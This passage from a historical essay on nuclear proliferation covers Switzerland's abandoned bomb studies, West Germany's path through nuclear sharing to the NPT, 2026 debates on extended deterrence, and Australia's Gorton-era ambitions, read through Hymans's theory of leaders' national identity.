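France tested its first nuclear weapon in February 1960, ending the monopoly that Bindschedler had set as the condition. A month later Jakob Annasohn, the new chief of the general staff, proposed asking the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union about buying weapons on purely commercial terms, which would have been quicker than making them. He also proposed offering France and Sweden cooperation on tests. Paul Chaudet, the defence minister, took the idea to the foreign minister, Max Petitpierre.

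Petitpierre's answer was so sharp that he later sent a milder version. He wrote that other countries would ridicule the Swiss for trying to imitate France and accuse them of sabotaging the disarmament talks then in progress. He thought the three powers would probably refuse, and that it would be worse if only the Soviet Union agreed, in order to embarrass Switzerland. He also feared for the government's side in the coming votes, so the campaigners had some influence before they lost. On 5 April 1960 the council sided with him and barred the military from inquiring abroad without a new council decision.

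The ministers did not ask foreign suppliers for a bomb because they expected an embarrassing refusal. Building one in Switzerland would also have depended on other countries. The uranium in Wimmis had come from Belgium with American and British consent, and the aircraft that would carry the bombs was French.

### The bomb estimate and the fighter bill

Three physicists carried out the 1963 feasibility study as volunteers, on top of their normal jobs. They estimated that a uranium bomb would cost about 720 million francs over 35 years and a plutonium bomb 2.1 billion over 27 years. They thought Switzerland could probably afford this if it did not rush. Spending would not exceed 200 million francs a year, even during construction of the plants, though this excluded the means of delivery. They worried more about the shortage of specialists and the lack of an obvious test site. The general staff's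 head of planning suggested underground explosions in a district where the army could seal off a radius of two or three kilometres.

The estimate for uranium looks low. In 1961 the government asked parliament for 871 million francs to buy 100 Mirage fighters, so by the physicists' figures the uranium programme would have cost less than the aircraft. By 1968 the general staff put the cost at 100 to 175 million francs a year for 15 years, or 1.5 to 2.6 billion in all. That sum was for 400 warheads, so part of the increase may reflect a bigger arsenal, but the gap still makes the earlier estimate hard to trust.

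On 24 April 1964 the Federal Council asked parliament for about 570 million francs more for the same Mirages, an overrun of roughly two-thirds. The same day, Annasohn applied for 20 million francs over three years to look for uranium, study centrifuges and investigate weapon design and testing. Parliament responded to the overrun by setting up the modern Swiss state's first investigative commission. In September the commission reported that the government had misled parliament, and the order shrank to 57 aircraft. Annasohn left his post at the end of the year, as did Etienne Primault, the air force commander, who had said in 1957 that an aircraft like the Mirage could carry atom bombs to Moscow.

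In June the council had already cut Annasohn's 20 million francs to the cost of one specialist. Stussi-Lauterburg treats the Mirage affair as decisive, and Cerutti reports that every author he consulted considers it a turning point. Both also show that ministers had doubts before the affair. When three of them discussed the physicists' report in November 1963, Willy Spühler, the energy minister, called a strategic deterrent "nonsense" and said he would vote no if he had to choose that day. Annasohn admitted that the project did not fit the existing financial plan. The meeting ended without a decision.

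The scandal was about the price of fighters, but it also hurt the case for the bomb, because the same department now had to defend another long-range estimate, for a technology Switzerland had never built. It also made secrecy harder to defend. Parliament would have to approve the programme's funding, and Paul Schmid, one of the three physicists, complained that constant lying about the work went against his character. Annasohn supported his request for openness, without success. The United States had apparently already heard about the physicists' report while they were still writing it. Stussi-Lauterburg thinks the Swiss work probably increased American efforts towards a non-proliferation treaty, because Washington feared the example more than it feared the Swiss. However, he found only hints of American unease in the files, and no threat that would explain the decision of June 1964.

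### A sceptical minister, a wrecked reactor and the treaty

Some planning survived the scandal. Nello Celio, who took over the military department in 1967, was surprised to learn that a year earlier the council had approved studies of centrifuges and fast breeder reactors, which make more plutonium than they consume. He wrote to his colleagues that such work clearly pointed to an intention to develop atom bombs and that his department should keep away from it. The planners wanted a team that would grow from 15 to 52 full-time staff, but Celio allowed only two or three. In July 1968 he moved to the finance department, and in 1969 that department refused to budget 1.5 million francs for centrifuges.

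On 21 January 1969 a fuel element exploded in the experimental reactor at Lucens and contaminated the cavern around it. The clean-up took years, according to Wildi's *Der Traum vom eigenen Reaktor*, a history of Swiss reactor development. BMK's *The Power Plant and the Bomb*, a paper from an Austrian ministry that is critical of nuclear power, describes the accident as the temporary end of the Swiss bomb project. The timing is evidence against this, because the government had already withheld the money in 1964 and Celio had blocked the larger team in 1967–68. By 1968 the planners also preferred enriched uranium, which was cheaper and needed no reactor. Cerutti does not mention Lucens. The accident did far more damage to hopes for a Swiss power reactor, although it may also have deprived the country of some specialists a weapons programme could have used.

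The NPT had a clearer effect. Spühler, by now foreign minister, proposed on 20 August 1968 that Switzerland sign it. Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia that night, and the government put off signing until 27 November 1969. Opponents in the upper house then delayed ratification until 9 March 1977. If a foreign threat had been driving Swiss policy, the invasion would have been the time to revive the programme, but the government only postponed its renunciation. Spühler argued for signing because nuclear weapons would not improve the country's defence, and because other states would start to ask what the Swiss wanted with nuclear technology if they stayed out of the treaty.

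Sweden and Switzerland were both neutral and had no formal ally. The Swiss military knew that Sweden was ahead, and Sweden also had an empty north where it could test. By 1965 polling showed that most Swedes opposed building a bomb, while most Swiss voters had just rejected a ban on one. These questions are slightly different, but the two governments clearly faced different public pressure, and neither built a bomb. In both countries, ministers found it easier to order more studies than to decide, and the bomb had to compete for money with an expensive fighter aircraft. Swedish officials also helped persuade the Swiss to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty by telling them that neutral states had a duty to do so.

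### The committee that lasted until 1988

On 30 April 1969, seven months before Switzerland signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the military department created a Working Committee for Nuclear Issues. Its task was to keep Switzerland a "threshold country", one with enough knowledge to start a weapons programme if the treaty collapsed. The officials had in mind a case in which Germany also built a bomb.

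This was hedging on a very small scale. From 1970 to 1972 the committee's work cost 67,949 francs, including payments to two physicists, whereas the general staff had wanted at least 100 million a year for a real programme. The members met 27 times in almost 20 years. They kept up a technical study of how Switzerland could reach the threshold, and at one point looked into a makeshift bomb. They had no plant that could produce fissile material, so a later government would have had only some papers and a few experts to start from. Johann Jakob Vischer, chief of the general staff in the early 1970s, doubted that the government clearly wanted to be a threshold power.

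The committee also lost track of the uranium the country already had. Its members discussed several times how Switzerland might buy and store natural uranium, but nobody mentioned the five and a half tonnes in Wimmis, although a member of parliament had described the stock in a magazine in 1958. The Federal Council put that uranium under international control in 1981. In 1985 the German military attaché, who knew the committee's studies by title and author, asked for copies. The technical secretary proposed a swap, but it is unclear whether it took place. He had evidently forgotten that such contacts needed the Federal Council's permission.

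At the end of that year the chairman, Gérard de Loes, asked the defence minister to have the government confirm that it still wanted threshold status. He got no clear backing and began to talk of closing the committee. In 1987 Paul Rechsteiner, a member of parliament, asked whether the committee still existed and why. The members eventually voted to dissolve it, with one abstention, and the new defence minister, Arnold Koller, approved the decision on 1 November 1988.

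## West Germany: nuclear weapons shared through an alliance

In the 1950s and 1960s many European governments feared a German bomb, and the Swiss officials who kept a bomb option on paper had one in mind. West Germany bordered two communist states, and Soviet conventional forces in the region were stronger than any NATO could assemble. Unlike Sweden and Switzerland, it had a nuclear-armed ally with hundreds of thousands of troops on its soil. This security guarantee did not remove its interest in a bomb, and in 1957 it joined a secret project to develop one. It did not sign the NPT until 28 November 1969, and it ratified the treaty only in 1975.

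### A promise with gaps in it

In 1954 Chancellor Konrad Adenauer promised that West Germany would not make nuclear weapons on its own territory. In return, the Western allies restored its sovereignty and let it rearm inside NATO. Lanoszka (2018) points out in *Atomic Assurance*, a study of American alliances, that the promise did not stop the government from making weapons in another country. Adenauer also thought the promise could lapse. When President Kennedy asked him on 21 November 1961 whether he still stood by it, Adenauer said he did, as long as "circumstances remain unchanged". He claimed that John Foster Dulles, the former secretary of state, had accepted this condition, but a State Department study the next year could not confirm it.

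By 1956, President Eisenhower's defence policy, which used nuclear weapons as a cheaper substitute for troops, worried West Germany for two reasons. First, a war might destroy the country. A NATO exercise in 1955 simulated a nuclear conflict on allied territory and estimated more than five million West German casualties. Second, the United States might withdraw the soldiers that nuclear weapons could replace. On 13 July 1956 the *New York Times* reported that the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, Admiral Radford, wanted to cut the US Army by a third. Adenauer wrote to Dulles that Europe was losing confidence in the United States. That autumn he predicted in a letter that American troops would leave Germany within four years. His fear had some basis, since *Stuck Onshore* (2024) describes a failed American attempt to withdraw the troops from Western Europe during the first decade of the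 Cold War.

Eisenhower kept the divisions in Europe, partly because he thought removing them would damage Adenauer unacceptably. Adenauer looked for an alternative anyway. In October 1956 he moved Franz Josef Strauss, his minister for atomic affairs, to the defence ministry. In February 1957 he told a press conference that West Germany and France might produce nuclear weapons together on French territory. Eighteen leading physicists publicly refused in April to work on any such weapon. By December his government had quietly begun a joint project with France and Italy, which did not break the letter of the 1954 promise. Charles de Gaulle cancelled the project in June 1958, after returning to power in France.

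West Germany did not try again. It was unlikely to find another European partner, and a purely national programme would have risked discovery and censure. Discovery was not what ended the earlier joint project, however. American officials knew that the three governments were working together on something, but not how far it involved nuclear weapons. Even with allied armies all over the country, outsiders could not work out what the West German government intended. In 1962 American officials investigated whether the French and the Germans were still cooperating on weapons and found "no concrete evidence". Bollfrass's *Strategic Gossip* reports that French officials' warnings about secret German reprocessing alarmed the British as late as March 1969.

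### Whose warheads, whose aircraft

Nuclear sharing let West Germany take part in using nuclear weapons without owning any. The warheads belong to the United States, and American troops guard them in the host country. The host supplies aircraft that can carry conventional or nuclear bombs, and its pilots train to drop them. In a war, the American president would have to release the weapons, and the host government would have to order its pilots to fly. The host can therefore refuse to take part, but it cannot use the weapons on its own, and the United States can always send its own aircraft instead.

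George McGhee, the American ambassador, called West Germany "actually the third largest nuclear country in the world" because of the weapons stationed there, a remark quoted in the National Security Archive's *West German Conservatives Feared Signing NPT Would Leave the Federal Republic "Defenseless"*. The sharing arrangement still exists. Bell (2022), in a dissertation, assumes that six allies take part, among them Belgium, Germany, Greece, Italy and the Netherlands. He argues that they choose to take part, accepting extra cost and opposition at home in return for protection, closer ties to Washington and a higher standing in NATO.

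Sharing did not give the West Germans control, which Strauss in particular wanted. He would buy large amounts of American arms only if West Germany got a more direct say over the use of nuclear weapons on its territory. Washington responded by proposing the Multilateral Force (MLF), a NATO fleet that would carry nuclear missiles and have crews from several countries. The British preferred to keep their own deterrent, and de Gaulle disliked anything that tied Western Europe more closely to the United States. Poland and East Germany feared that the fleet would give the West Germans access to the bomb, and the Soviet Union eventually refused any non-proliferation treaty that allowed it. West Germany ended up as the only real supporter. Kennedy had suspected that even the Germans might lose interest once they realised "how little they were getting for their money". The Johnson administration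 quietly gave up on the MLF between late 1964 and early 1965.

NATO created the Nuclear Planning Group in its place. Members without nuclear weapons receive information about the alliance's nuclear forces and discuss how it might use them, but the group cannot decide on their use. Lanoszka calls this a defeat for the West German government, which had asked for a share in the nuclear hardware.

### Satisfied or coerced

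One common reading of what happened next is that American protection and a voice in planning satisfied the West German demand for nuclear weapons. The other is Gerzhoy's argument, in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* (2015), that a protector may also have to threaten its ally with military abandonment.

Confidence in American protection explains the start of West German interest in nuclear weapons better than its end. Interest rose in the summer and autumn of 1956, when American protection looked weaker. But renewed confidence did not end the weapons project, because de Gaulle cancelled it while Adenauer was still worried. Confidence did not return under Kennedy either. He wanted NATO to be able to answer a limited attack without nuclear weapons, and Strauss thought this would tempt the Soviet Union to launch such an attack. The Nuclear Planning Group did not resolve West German security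 concerns either. In January 1968, more than a year after NATO had agreed to create the group, Chancellor Kurt Kiesinger told his defence council that the draft NPT was a real danger to the country's long-term security.

Gerzhoy starts from the premise that an ally in a dangerous place can never fully trust its protector, whose intentions may change, so it will want both a guarantee and a bomb of its own. According to Miller (2016), in *Article Review 50*, Gerzhoy finds that 12 of 27 American clients explored or pursued nuclear weapons during the Cold War despite American protection. In his theory, the protector must threaten to leave if the ally keeps seeking the bomb and promise to stay if it stops, and this works when the ally depends heavily on the protector's forces. Miller finds the argument convincing but asks why West Germany did not anticipate the threat and avoid seeking the bomb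 in the first place. He suggests that the United States had no reputation for punishing such behaviour until the 1970s.

Several American statements fit this account. Kennedy told the British that if West Germany broke its 1954 promise, the United States would consider "hauling out" of Europe, according to the National Security Archive's *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty and the German Nuclear Question*. But because he said this to the British, it could have coerced West Germany only if its government heard about it. Walt Rostow, Johnson's national security adviser, made the more important statement in February 1968. He told Rainer Barzel, the leader of Kiesinger's party group in parliament, that a Germany which refused the NPT and armed itself would "tear apart the Alliance" and might well be destroyed.

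Lanoszka gives three reasons not to put much weight on that conversation. West German leaders had already decided against a national bomb by then. The Johnson administration had chosen to rely on patience and friendly persuasion. And when Barzel wrote up the meeting for Kiesinger, he left the threat out. Kiesinger never signed the treaty in any case. Gerzhoy attributes the softening of Kiesinger's language during 1967 to heavy American pressure, but Lanoszka thinks the earlier harsh words may have been a bargaining position. Moser (1967), an official of the American arms control agency, noted in the March report *Consultations with the FRG* that Washington had "stood foursquare" with the West Germans on keeping the MLF option open under the treaty. An official could hardly have claimed this if Washington had relied mainly on threats.

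The United States also found it hard to push West Germany in a long dispute over money. American soldiers stationed there spent dollars, which drained American gold reserves, so Washington asked the West Germans to offset the loss by buying American weapons. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told his counterpart that without these purchases the United States could not accept the gold drain caused by its forces in Germany. Under the 1964 agreement, West Germany paid $267 million of a promised $1.14 billion in the first year, or 23 percent. However, this shows only that the threat to leave was weak when the issue was money. West German leaders could reasonably think that the Americans might abandon Europe over a German bomb, even if they would not do so over unpaid bills.

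### Why Brandt signed

West Germany signed the NPT after a change of government. The previous government, under Kiesinger, was a coalition of his Christian Democrats, their Bavarian allies led by Strauss, and the Social Democrats led by Willy Brandt, the foreign minister. Strauss threatened to resign and bring down the government if it agreed to the treaty, and conservatives compared it to the Treaty of Versailles. They objected partly because the treaty gave their country a lower status than Britain and France, and partly because it might harm the nuclear industry, since international inspectors might include Soviet citizens who could learn commercial secrets.

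The superpowers made concessions on several of these points. They agreed that inspectors from EURATOM, the European Community's nuclear agency, could carry out the IAEA's controls in West Germany. They limited the treaty to 25 years instead of making it permanent. The United States also accepted that a future European federation could have nuclear weapons if Britain or France belonged to it.

These concessions were not enough for the conservatives. Brandt wanted to sign partly to improve relations with Eastern Europe and the Soviet Union, a policy known as Ostpolitik. The Soviet bloc regarded a West German signature as one test of his sincerity. After the treaty opened for signature in July 1968, he wrote to Kiesinger that the "credibility of our détente policy" depended on joining it, according to the Wilson Center's *The Federal Republic of Germany and the NPT, 1967-1969*. He became chancellor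 in October 1969, at the head of a coalition without the conservatives, and his government signed within weeks. According to one American document from the time, an "absence of pressure" reduced German resistance.

Still, the alliance affected the decision even when Washington made no threats. Brandt warned that if West Germany refused to sign, no one would show solidarity with it or defend it. His adviser Egon Bahr wrote that it could not risk acting alone against its allies, and that straining relations with the United States was the more serious danger. Kiesinger said in 1969 that "there is of course nothing you can do against a superpower". In the earlier rule, B < C + pS, the penalty S was very large, and West German politicians had worked this out for themselves. Dependence on American forces did restrain West Germany, as Gerzhoy's theory holds, but there is little evidence for the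 other half of the theory, that an explicit threat was necessary.

West Germany kept its nuclear technology after signing. In 1970 the political scientist George Quester estimated that within several years the spent fuel from its power stations would contain enough new plutonium each year for 200 bombs. By 1976 the country had seven power reactors operating and twelve under construction, and it could both reprocess fuel and enrich uranium. It therefore had a much greater latent ability to build the bomb after renouncing it than Sweden or Switzerland ever had.

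### Preventing interest and reversing it

Lanoszka concludes from the cases of West Germany, Japan and South Korea that a protector can prevent an ally from becoming interested in nuclear weapons more easily than it can end that interest afterwards. He thinks allies judge a guarantee mainly by the troops on their soil, because written promises are vague and no world government can enforce them. Troops are visible every day and would fight from the start of a war. An ally that starts seeking a bomb has usually begun to doubt that the troops will stay, so threatening to remove them confirms the doubt. The protector then has to use economic or technological pressure, which had little effect on a country as rich as West Germany.

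Lanoszka's argument is persuasive about threats, but West Germany is weaker evidence on reversal than he suggests. He counts a wide range of actions as "nuclear proliferation-related behavior", including support for the MLF, delay over the treaty and investment in centrifuges. By that definition, the behavior lasted from about 1956 to 1969. If only an actual attempt to develop weapons counts, it lasted a few months and a French president ended it, so it is little evidence for or against American power. The argument about troops also has a gap, because West Germany did not resume seeking a bomb after it agreed in 1967 to a deal that allowed the United States to withdraw 35,000 military personnel and Britain 5,000. Lanoszka could answer that his theory concerns large withdrawals that the protector makes unilaterally, and this one was negotiated.

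In *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation*, Bleek and Lorber (2013) combined a statistical analysis of many countries with a case study of South Korea from the late 1960s to the mid-1980s. They concluded that security guarantees significantly reduce the tendency of protected states to seek nuclear weapons. Dan Reiter (2014), in *Security Commitments and Nuclear Proliferation*, also argues that protection can reduce this demand. Narang finds that the more precise and institutionalised a state's alliance with a nuclear power is, the less likely that state is to pursue its own weapon.

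The raw counts seem to contradict them. Gerzhoy's 12 out of 27 is 44 percent of American clients. Lanoszka notes that five of the fourteen NATO members that started without nuclear weapons had at least considered them by the 1970s, compared with one of seven members of the Warsaw Pact. The explanation may be that the United States gives guarantees mostly to countries in danger, which have more reason to want a bomb.

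An invented example shows how much this can distort a comparison. Suppose a guarantee lowers a threatened state's chance of exploring nuclear weapons from 60 to 40 percent, while a safe state's chance is 10 percent with or without one. Suppose also that the protector gives guarantees to most of the threatened states and few of the safe ones.

| | Threatened states that explore | Safe states that explore | Total |
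|---|---|---|---|
| Protected | 12 of 30 | 1 of 10 | 13 of 40 (33%) |
| Unprotected | 6 of 10 | 3 of 30 | 9 of 40 (23%) |

In this case, protected states explore the bomb more often even though the guarantee works. Researchers try to correct for this by comparing states that face similar threats, but the result depends on how well they measure threat. Guarantees can also look more effective than they are, because a protector may give its firmest promises to allies it already trusts not to build the bomb, and who would have held back anyway. Phillips, in *Securing guarantees*, adds that nuclear ambitions can themselves strengthen a great power's commitment, so the guarantee may partly result from the behaviour it is supposed to explain. The MLF was an offer of stronger commitment made in response to such ambitions.

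Miller reports Gerzhoy's complaint that many datasets omit West Germany's interest in nuclear weapons. These datasets count one of the most heavily protected countries in the world as never having sought them, which makes security guarantees appear more effective than they were.

### The guarantee in 2026

The public version of the 2026 US National Defense Strategy, released on 23 January, does not mention extended deterrence, which every American administration since the Second World War had endorsed, according to the National Institute for Public Policy (2026). The European Parliamentary Research Service's *The United States' 2026 National Defence Strategy* (2026) explains that the strategy asks European allies to take primary responsibility for their own conventional defence, with "critical but more limited" American support. KCSI's *The 2026 U.S. National Defense Strategy* cautions that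 the public text is only the unclassified summary of a longer document, so the omission does not prove that Washington has changed its nuclear commitments.

The omission still breaks with earlier practice. Each Nuclear Posture Review from 2010 to 2022 argued that a credible American nuclear umbrella helps stop allies from building their own weapons, according to a Congressional Research Service report summarised by Legis1, a legislative news site. If Lanoszka is right about troops, the plan for a smaller conventional role should worry allies more than the missing phrase. That plan is also closer to what alarmed Adenauer in 1956.

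France has offered a partial supplement. On 2 March 2026, President Emmanuel Macron announced a policy of "forward deterrence" and the first increase in French warheads since 1992, according to CSIS's *Macron's Île-Longue Speech*. France had about 290 warheads at the time. OSW's *Sovereign, yet forward-oriented towards Europe* (2026) names seven allies covered by the plan: Germany, Poland, the Netherlands, Belgium, Denmark, Greece and Sweden. They would take part in French nuclear exercises, and French strategic aircraft could deploy to their territory for limited periods. Dawn's *France to increase nuclear warheads, work with allies to protect Europe* gives the number of partners as eight, presumably including Britain, which has its own nuclear weapons.

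Macron described the plan as complementary to NATO, and it gives the allies less than American nuclear sharing does. OSW says France does not envisage stationing its nuclear weapons in those countries. France would provide the aircraft and warheads and decide whether to use them. A German government that accepted the offer would gain French protection in addition to American protection, but it would have no part in delivering the weapons and could not veto a French strike. Strauss wanted more than that in 1960. The French force is also far smaller than the American one, although a second protector might help if the main fear is that the United States will leave.

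Germany is again debating whether to have its own nuclear weapons. In *German Nuclear Independence From Washington?*, Payne (2026) writes that West Germany's signing of the NPT in 1969 had seemingly settled the question. In January 2026 the broadcaster n-tv reported new calls for Germany to have tactical nuclear weapons, and a few days later it reported that most Germans opposed having their own. Payne doubts that Germany will leave the NPT under present conditions. To acquire its own nuclear weapons, Germany would also have to abandon the 1990 treaty on reunification, in which it renounced them again.

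Poland's debate is part of a wider discussion of "friendly proliferation", the idea that the spread of nuclear weapons to American allies might be acceptable or even useful. Dalton (2026) finds officials, politicians and analysts making this case in Warsaw, Seoul, Tokyo and Washington, and complains that they often present it as a casual hypothetical. Washington's attitude matters because fear of losing American protection restrained Brandt and Bahr. An ally has less reason to fear that penalty if it expects the United States to leave anyway, or to accept the ally's bomb.

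## Australia: the Gorton government and the role of leaders' beliefs

Australia, like West Germany, relied on the United States for protection, and in the 1950s and 1960s most of its leaders were just as anxious to keep it. But John Gorton, prime minister from 1968 to 1971, wanted an Australian bomb and was prepared to annoy Washington over it. He lost office before he got one, and in January 1973 a new government ratified the NPT. The political scientist Jacques Hymans thinks a government seeks the bomb when its leader holds a particular, rather rare belief about his own country. In *Isotopes and Identity* (2000), he set out the Australian evidence from archives in Australia, Europe and the United States.

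### Hosting British tests and asking for British weapons

Robert Menzies, prime minister from 1949 to 1966, agreed in 1950 to let Britain test nuclear weapons in Australia. He did not consult his cabinet or ask for anything in return. Britain held its major tests there between 1952 and 1957. Hymans attributes the decision partly to loyalty to Britain and partly to the calculation that Britain would find it harder to abandon a country it needed for its bomb.

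The historian Wayne Reynolds says that Menzies himself wanted nuclear weapons. Hymans thinks this overstates the case. In 1958 Menzies turned down a British offer to discuss how a transfer of weapons might work, and the next year his cabinet rejected a proposal to acquire tactical ones. Philip Baxter, the English-born chemist who ran the Australian Atomic Energy Commission, kept asking for a reactor that could produce a stock of weapons-grade plutonium. The government bought a British research reactor that was unsuitable for this.

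Menzies came closest to asking for the bomb in June 1961. On 6 June the chiefs of staff reported that China might explode a nuclear device by the end of the year, a year earlier than the Americans expected. A week later the cabinet authorised Menzies to support a British plan for a test ban only if Britain recognised an obligation to provide Australia with "a nuclear capability" if it ever needed one. The Australians had in mind a last-minute handover of British weapons in a major war. Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, mentioned the American law against sharing nuclear secrets, and the Australians let the matter drop. By 1963 they had decided that a Chinese test was not so close, and they joined a partial test ban that year without asking for anything.

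China tested its first bomb in October 1964, and the quality of the device unsettled Australian experts. Britain, short of money, was starting to reduce its forces in Asia. Australia looked for a firmer ally rather than a bomb, a response consistent with Sagan's security model. From April 1965 it sent combat troops to fight beside the Americans in Vietnam. It also agreed to host American bases for submarine communications and satellites, which probably put it on the Soviet target list. Ministers discussed an independent nuclear capability in 1965 and postponed any action. In 1966 the next prime minister, Harold Holt, turned down a power reactor that Baxter had recommended largely for its military value. But before accepting IAEA inspections that year, Holt's government made sure the inspections would not rule out a weapons programme.

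### Gorton and the treaty

Holt drowned in December 1967, and the governing coalition chose Gorton to replace him. Gorton, a fighter pilot in the Second World War, had told the Senate in 1957 that Australia needed "some measure of atomic or hydrogen defense" because it could not rely entirely on weapons held by the United States or Britain.

In February 1968 the defence department's planners recommended joining the NPT. The government's Defence Committee discussed this on 21 March. James Plimsoll, the top official at External Affairs, wanted Australia to sign. He argued that the treaty would help to keep the bomb out of Indonesia, and that Australia needed American goodwill because it could not build a credible deterrent. His department had explained to its minister nine days earlier that a credible deterrent against a nuclear power would require weapons that could survive a first strike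 and still reach an enemy on another continent.

Baxter and C. L. S. Hewitt, Gorton's principal secretary, replied that Australia could build a credible deterrent if it wanted one. Hewitt also objected to foreign inspectors in the country. Even Henry Bland of the defence department, who belonged to neither camp, said that Australia could not be expected to go along with the United States on everything. In April, Hewitt wrote to Gorton asking whether the Americans would really use nuclear weapons to defend Australia, then or in 24 years' time.

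Gorton told the British high commissioner that year that Australia would not sign, or would sign and not ratify, though he thought it stupid to sign a treaty with the intention of not ratifying it. He expected the United States and Britain to put pressure on him and said this would make no difference, but they applied little. President Nixon wanted allies to carry more of their own defence. William McMahon, who became external affairs minister in November 1969 and supported the treaty, privately asked the Americans to intervene, but Nixon would not.

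In February 1970 Australia signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty without ratifying it, the compromise that Gorton had called stupid. Hymans attributes this to the struggle inside Gorton's government, but why Australia signed then is still unclear. West Germany's signature three months earlier may have had some influence. A French official in Canberra suspected that Britain had required Australia to sign in return for a share in the British centrifuge project. If he was right, Gorton may have seen signing as a route towards the bomb.

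### The reactor at Jervis Bay

While the argument over the treaty went on, the Department of Supply and scientists from Baxter's commission estimated the cost of two ways to build a bomb. A power reactor programme would cost A$144 million and make enough weapons-grade plutonium for 30 fission bombs a year, while an enrichment plant would cost A$184 million and supply uranium for at least ten thermonuclear weapons a year. They expected either programme to take seven to ten years at most.

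Gorton presented the reactor to voters as economic development. In October 1969, opening his election campaign, he proposed a 500-megawatt nuclear power station at Jervis Bay, on the coast south of Sydney. The cabinet had read a franker version in August. David Fairbairn, the minister for national development, wrote that over 25 years the station would produce six tons of plutonium, which would be available for fast breeder reactors "or other special purposes". By the IAEA's measure of 8 kg, that is a large number of bombs:

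6,000 kg ÷ 25 years = 240 kg a year

240 kg ÷ 8 kg = 30 bombs a year

This matches the output of the plutonium programme that the Department of Supply had costed. But, as in Sweden, a reactor run to produce cheap electricity would not have made good weapons plutonium.

The government required the reactor to use "indigenous fuel", so bidders had to offer a design that ran on natural uranium or provide the technology to enrich it. This requirement appealed to economic nationalists and favoured designs that suited a weapons programme. Baxter wanted the Canadian CANDU, a heavy-water reactor and the most useful of the bids for making bombs. But he could not say so, because officially the government was buying a power station. In November 1970 Maurice Timbs, a fellow commissioner, complained in a confidential memo that the CANDU had made the shortlist "merely because it is capable of operating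 wholly on natural uranium". Outside engineers had found only a British and a German design worth further study. Timbs added that the commission would not object if the government chose the CANDU for other reasons. The commission's scientists recommended the British reactor, and Baxter accepted their judgment. One of them, Keith Alder, later told Hymans that no sane person would try to make plutonium in it.

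Gorton denied for decades that the project had any link to weapons. In 1999 he told the *Sydney Morning Herald* that besides generating electricity "it could, if you decided later on, it could make an atomic bomb".

Gorton lost office in March 1971, before the cabinet made a final decision. McMahon, a former treasurer, succeeded him and deferred the reactor. He thought it cost too much and was inconsistent with Australia having signed the NPT.

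Baxter meanwhile was pursuing a uranium enrichment plant with French help. Prospectors had found huge uranium deposits in northern Australia in 1970, and the country could earn more by enriching its uranium before selling it. Between July 1971 and February 1972, Australian engineers three times visited Pierrelatte, the plant that enriched uranium for French nuclear weapons. In handwritten notes, Baxter worked out how many bombs such a plant could supply. Even McMahon, who disliked spending money, might have approved a plant that promised a profit.

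The Labor Party won the election of December 1972 and quickly ended all of this. Gough Whitlam's government ratified the NPT in January 1973 and cancelled the Jervis Bay reactor for good. It removed Baxter and the physicist Ernest Titterton, another supporter of the bomb, from their advisory posts. The French project fell through in a dispute over French nuclear tests in the Pacific. Whitlam also recognised communist China, and his defence minister said repeatedly that Australia faced no foreseeable threat for 15 years. An official strategy paper in 1975 still advised keeping enough technical capacity to reopen the question later.

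### Fear, pride and four kinds of leader

In *The Psychology of Nuclear Proliferation*, Hymans turned this history into a general theory. He argues that fear and pride lead a leader to build nuclear weapons, and that both come from the leader's national identity conception. The chapter *Leaders' national identity conceptions and nuclear choices* defines this as the leader's sense of what the nation naturally stands for and how high it naturally stands. A leader forms this conception before taking office, by comparing his country with a particular foreign nation or group. Australian conservatives compared Australia with communist China and its allies in Asia.

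The comparison has two dimensions, which Hymans calls solidarity and status. On solidarity, a leader with an oppositional conception sees the two sides as opposites with nothing in common, while one with a sportsmanlike conception thinks both belong to some larger community and can compete hard while accepting the same rules. On status, a nationalist, in Hymans's sense, believes his country is naturally the other's equal or superior, while a subaltern, a word from postcolonial studies, believes it is naturally the lesser one.

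Crossing the two dimensions gives four types, with different nuclear policies:

| Type | Emotion | Seeks the bomb? | Seeks its own nuclear technology? | Resists the NPT system? | Seeks a nuclear umbrella? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oppositional nationalist | Fear and pride | Likely | Likely | Likely | Unclear, leaning to yes |
| Oppositional subaltern | Fear | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely | Likely |
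| Sportsmanlike nationalist | Pride | Unlikely | Likely | Likely | Unlikely |
| Sportsmanlike subaltern | Neither | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unclear, leaning to no |

The theory depends on how fear and pride affect a leader's judgment. When an oppositional leader deals with the rival over something serious, he remembers painful events in his nation's past and feels the original fear again. A frightened person overrates the threat, misses distinctions and wants to act quickly. He also wants to stop feeling afraid, and owning a terrible weapon may ease his fear even if it makes his country a target.

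Pride then determines whether he confronts the rival or hides. A proud leader overestimates what his country can build, underestimates the chance of accidents, and prefers to act alone even when an ally could protect him more cheaply. A leader who is fearful but not proud looks for a protector instead, and keeps asking for firmer promises because none quite satisfies him. Menzies, who invited in British bombs and later asked for a commitment in writing, fits this description well.

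Hymans claims that the arrival of an oppositional nationalist leader is practically enough to produce a decision to build the bomb if the country has some nuclear experience and fairly intense dealings with its rival, and if the leader has a fair degree of control over the state. He expects such a leader to decide quickly and with little prior calculation.

### The results for France, India, Australia and Argentina

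A theory like this can't be tested if the only evidence for a leader's beliefs is his nuclear policy, so Hymans measured the beliefs separately, by analysing the content of leaders' speeches. *Measuring leaders' national identity conceptions* (Hymans 2009) explains that he looked only at how each leader placed the nation in relation to its main rival or rivals, leaving out most of what people mean by national identity.

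Hymans assessed dozens of leaders from four countries. According to his *Conclusion* (2009), only five clearly qualified as oppositional nationalists. They included Pierre Mendès France and Atal Behari Vajpayee, who made the decisions that gave France and India the bomb, and Gorton, who tried to get it for Australia and failed.

| Country | Technically capable from | Stronger rival | Decision to build, as Hymans dates it |
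|---|---|---|---|
| France | 1950 | Soviet Union | 1954, under Mendès France |
| India | 1958 | China | 1998, under Vajpayee |
| Australia | 1961 | China | None, despite Gorton's efforts |
| Argentina | 1961 | Brazil and Britain | None |

All four countries had the capacity to build the bomb, a stronger rival and an atomic energy agency with influence over top leaders, so these factors cannot explain why only two of them built it. France built it despite being a close American ally, while Argentina did not, despite its diplomatic isolation in the 1970s and 1980s.

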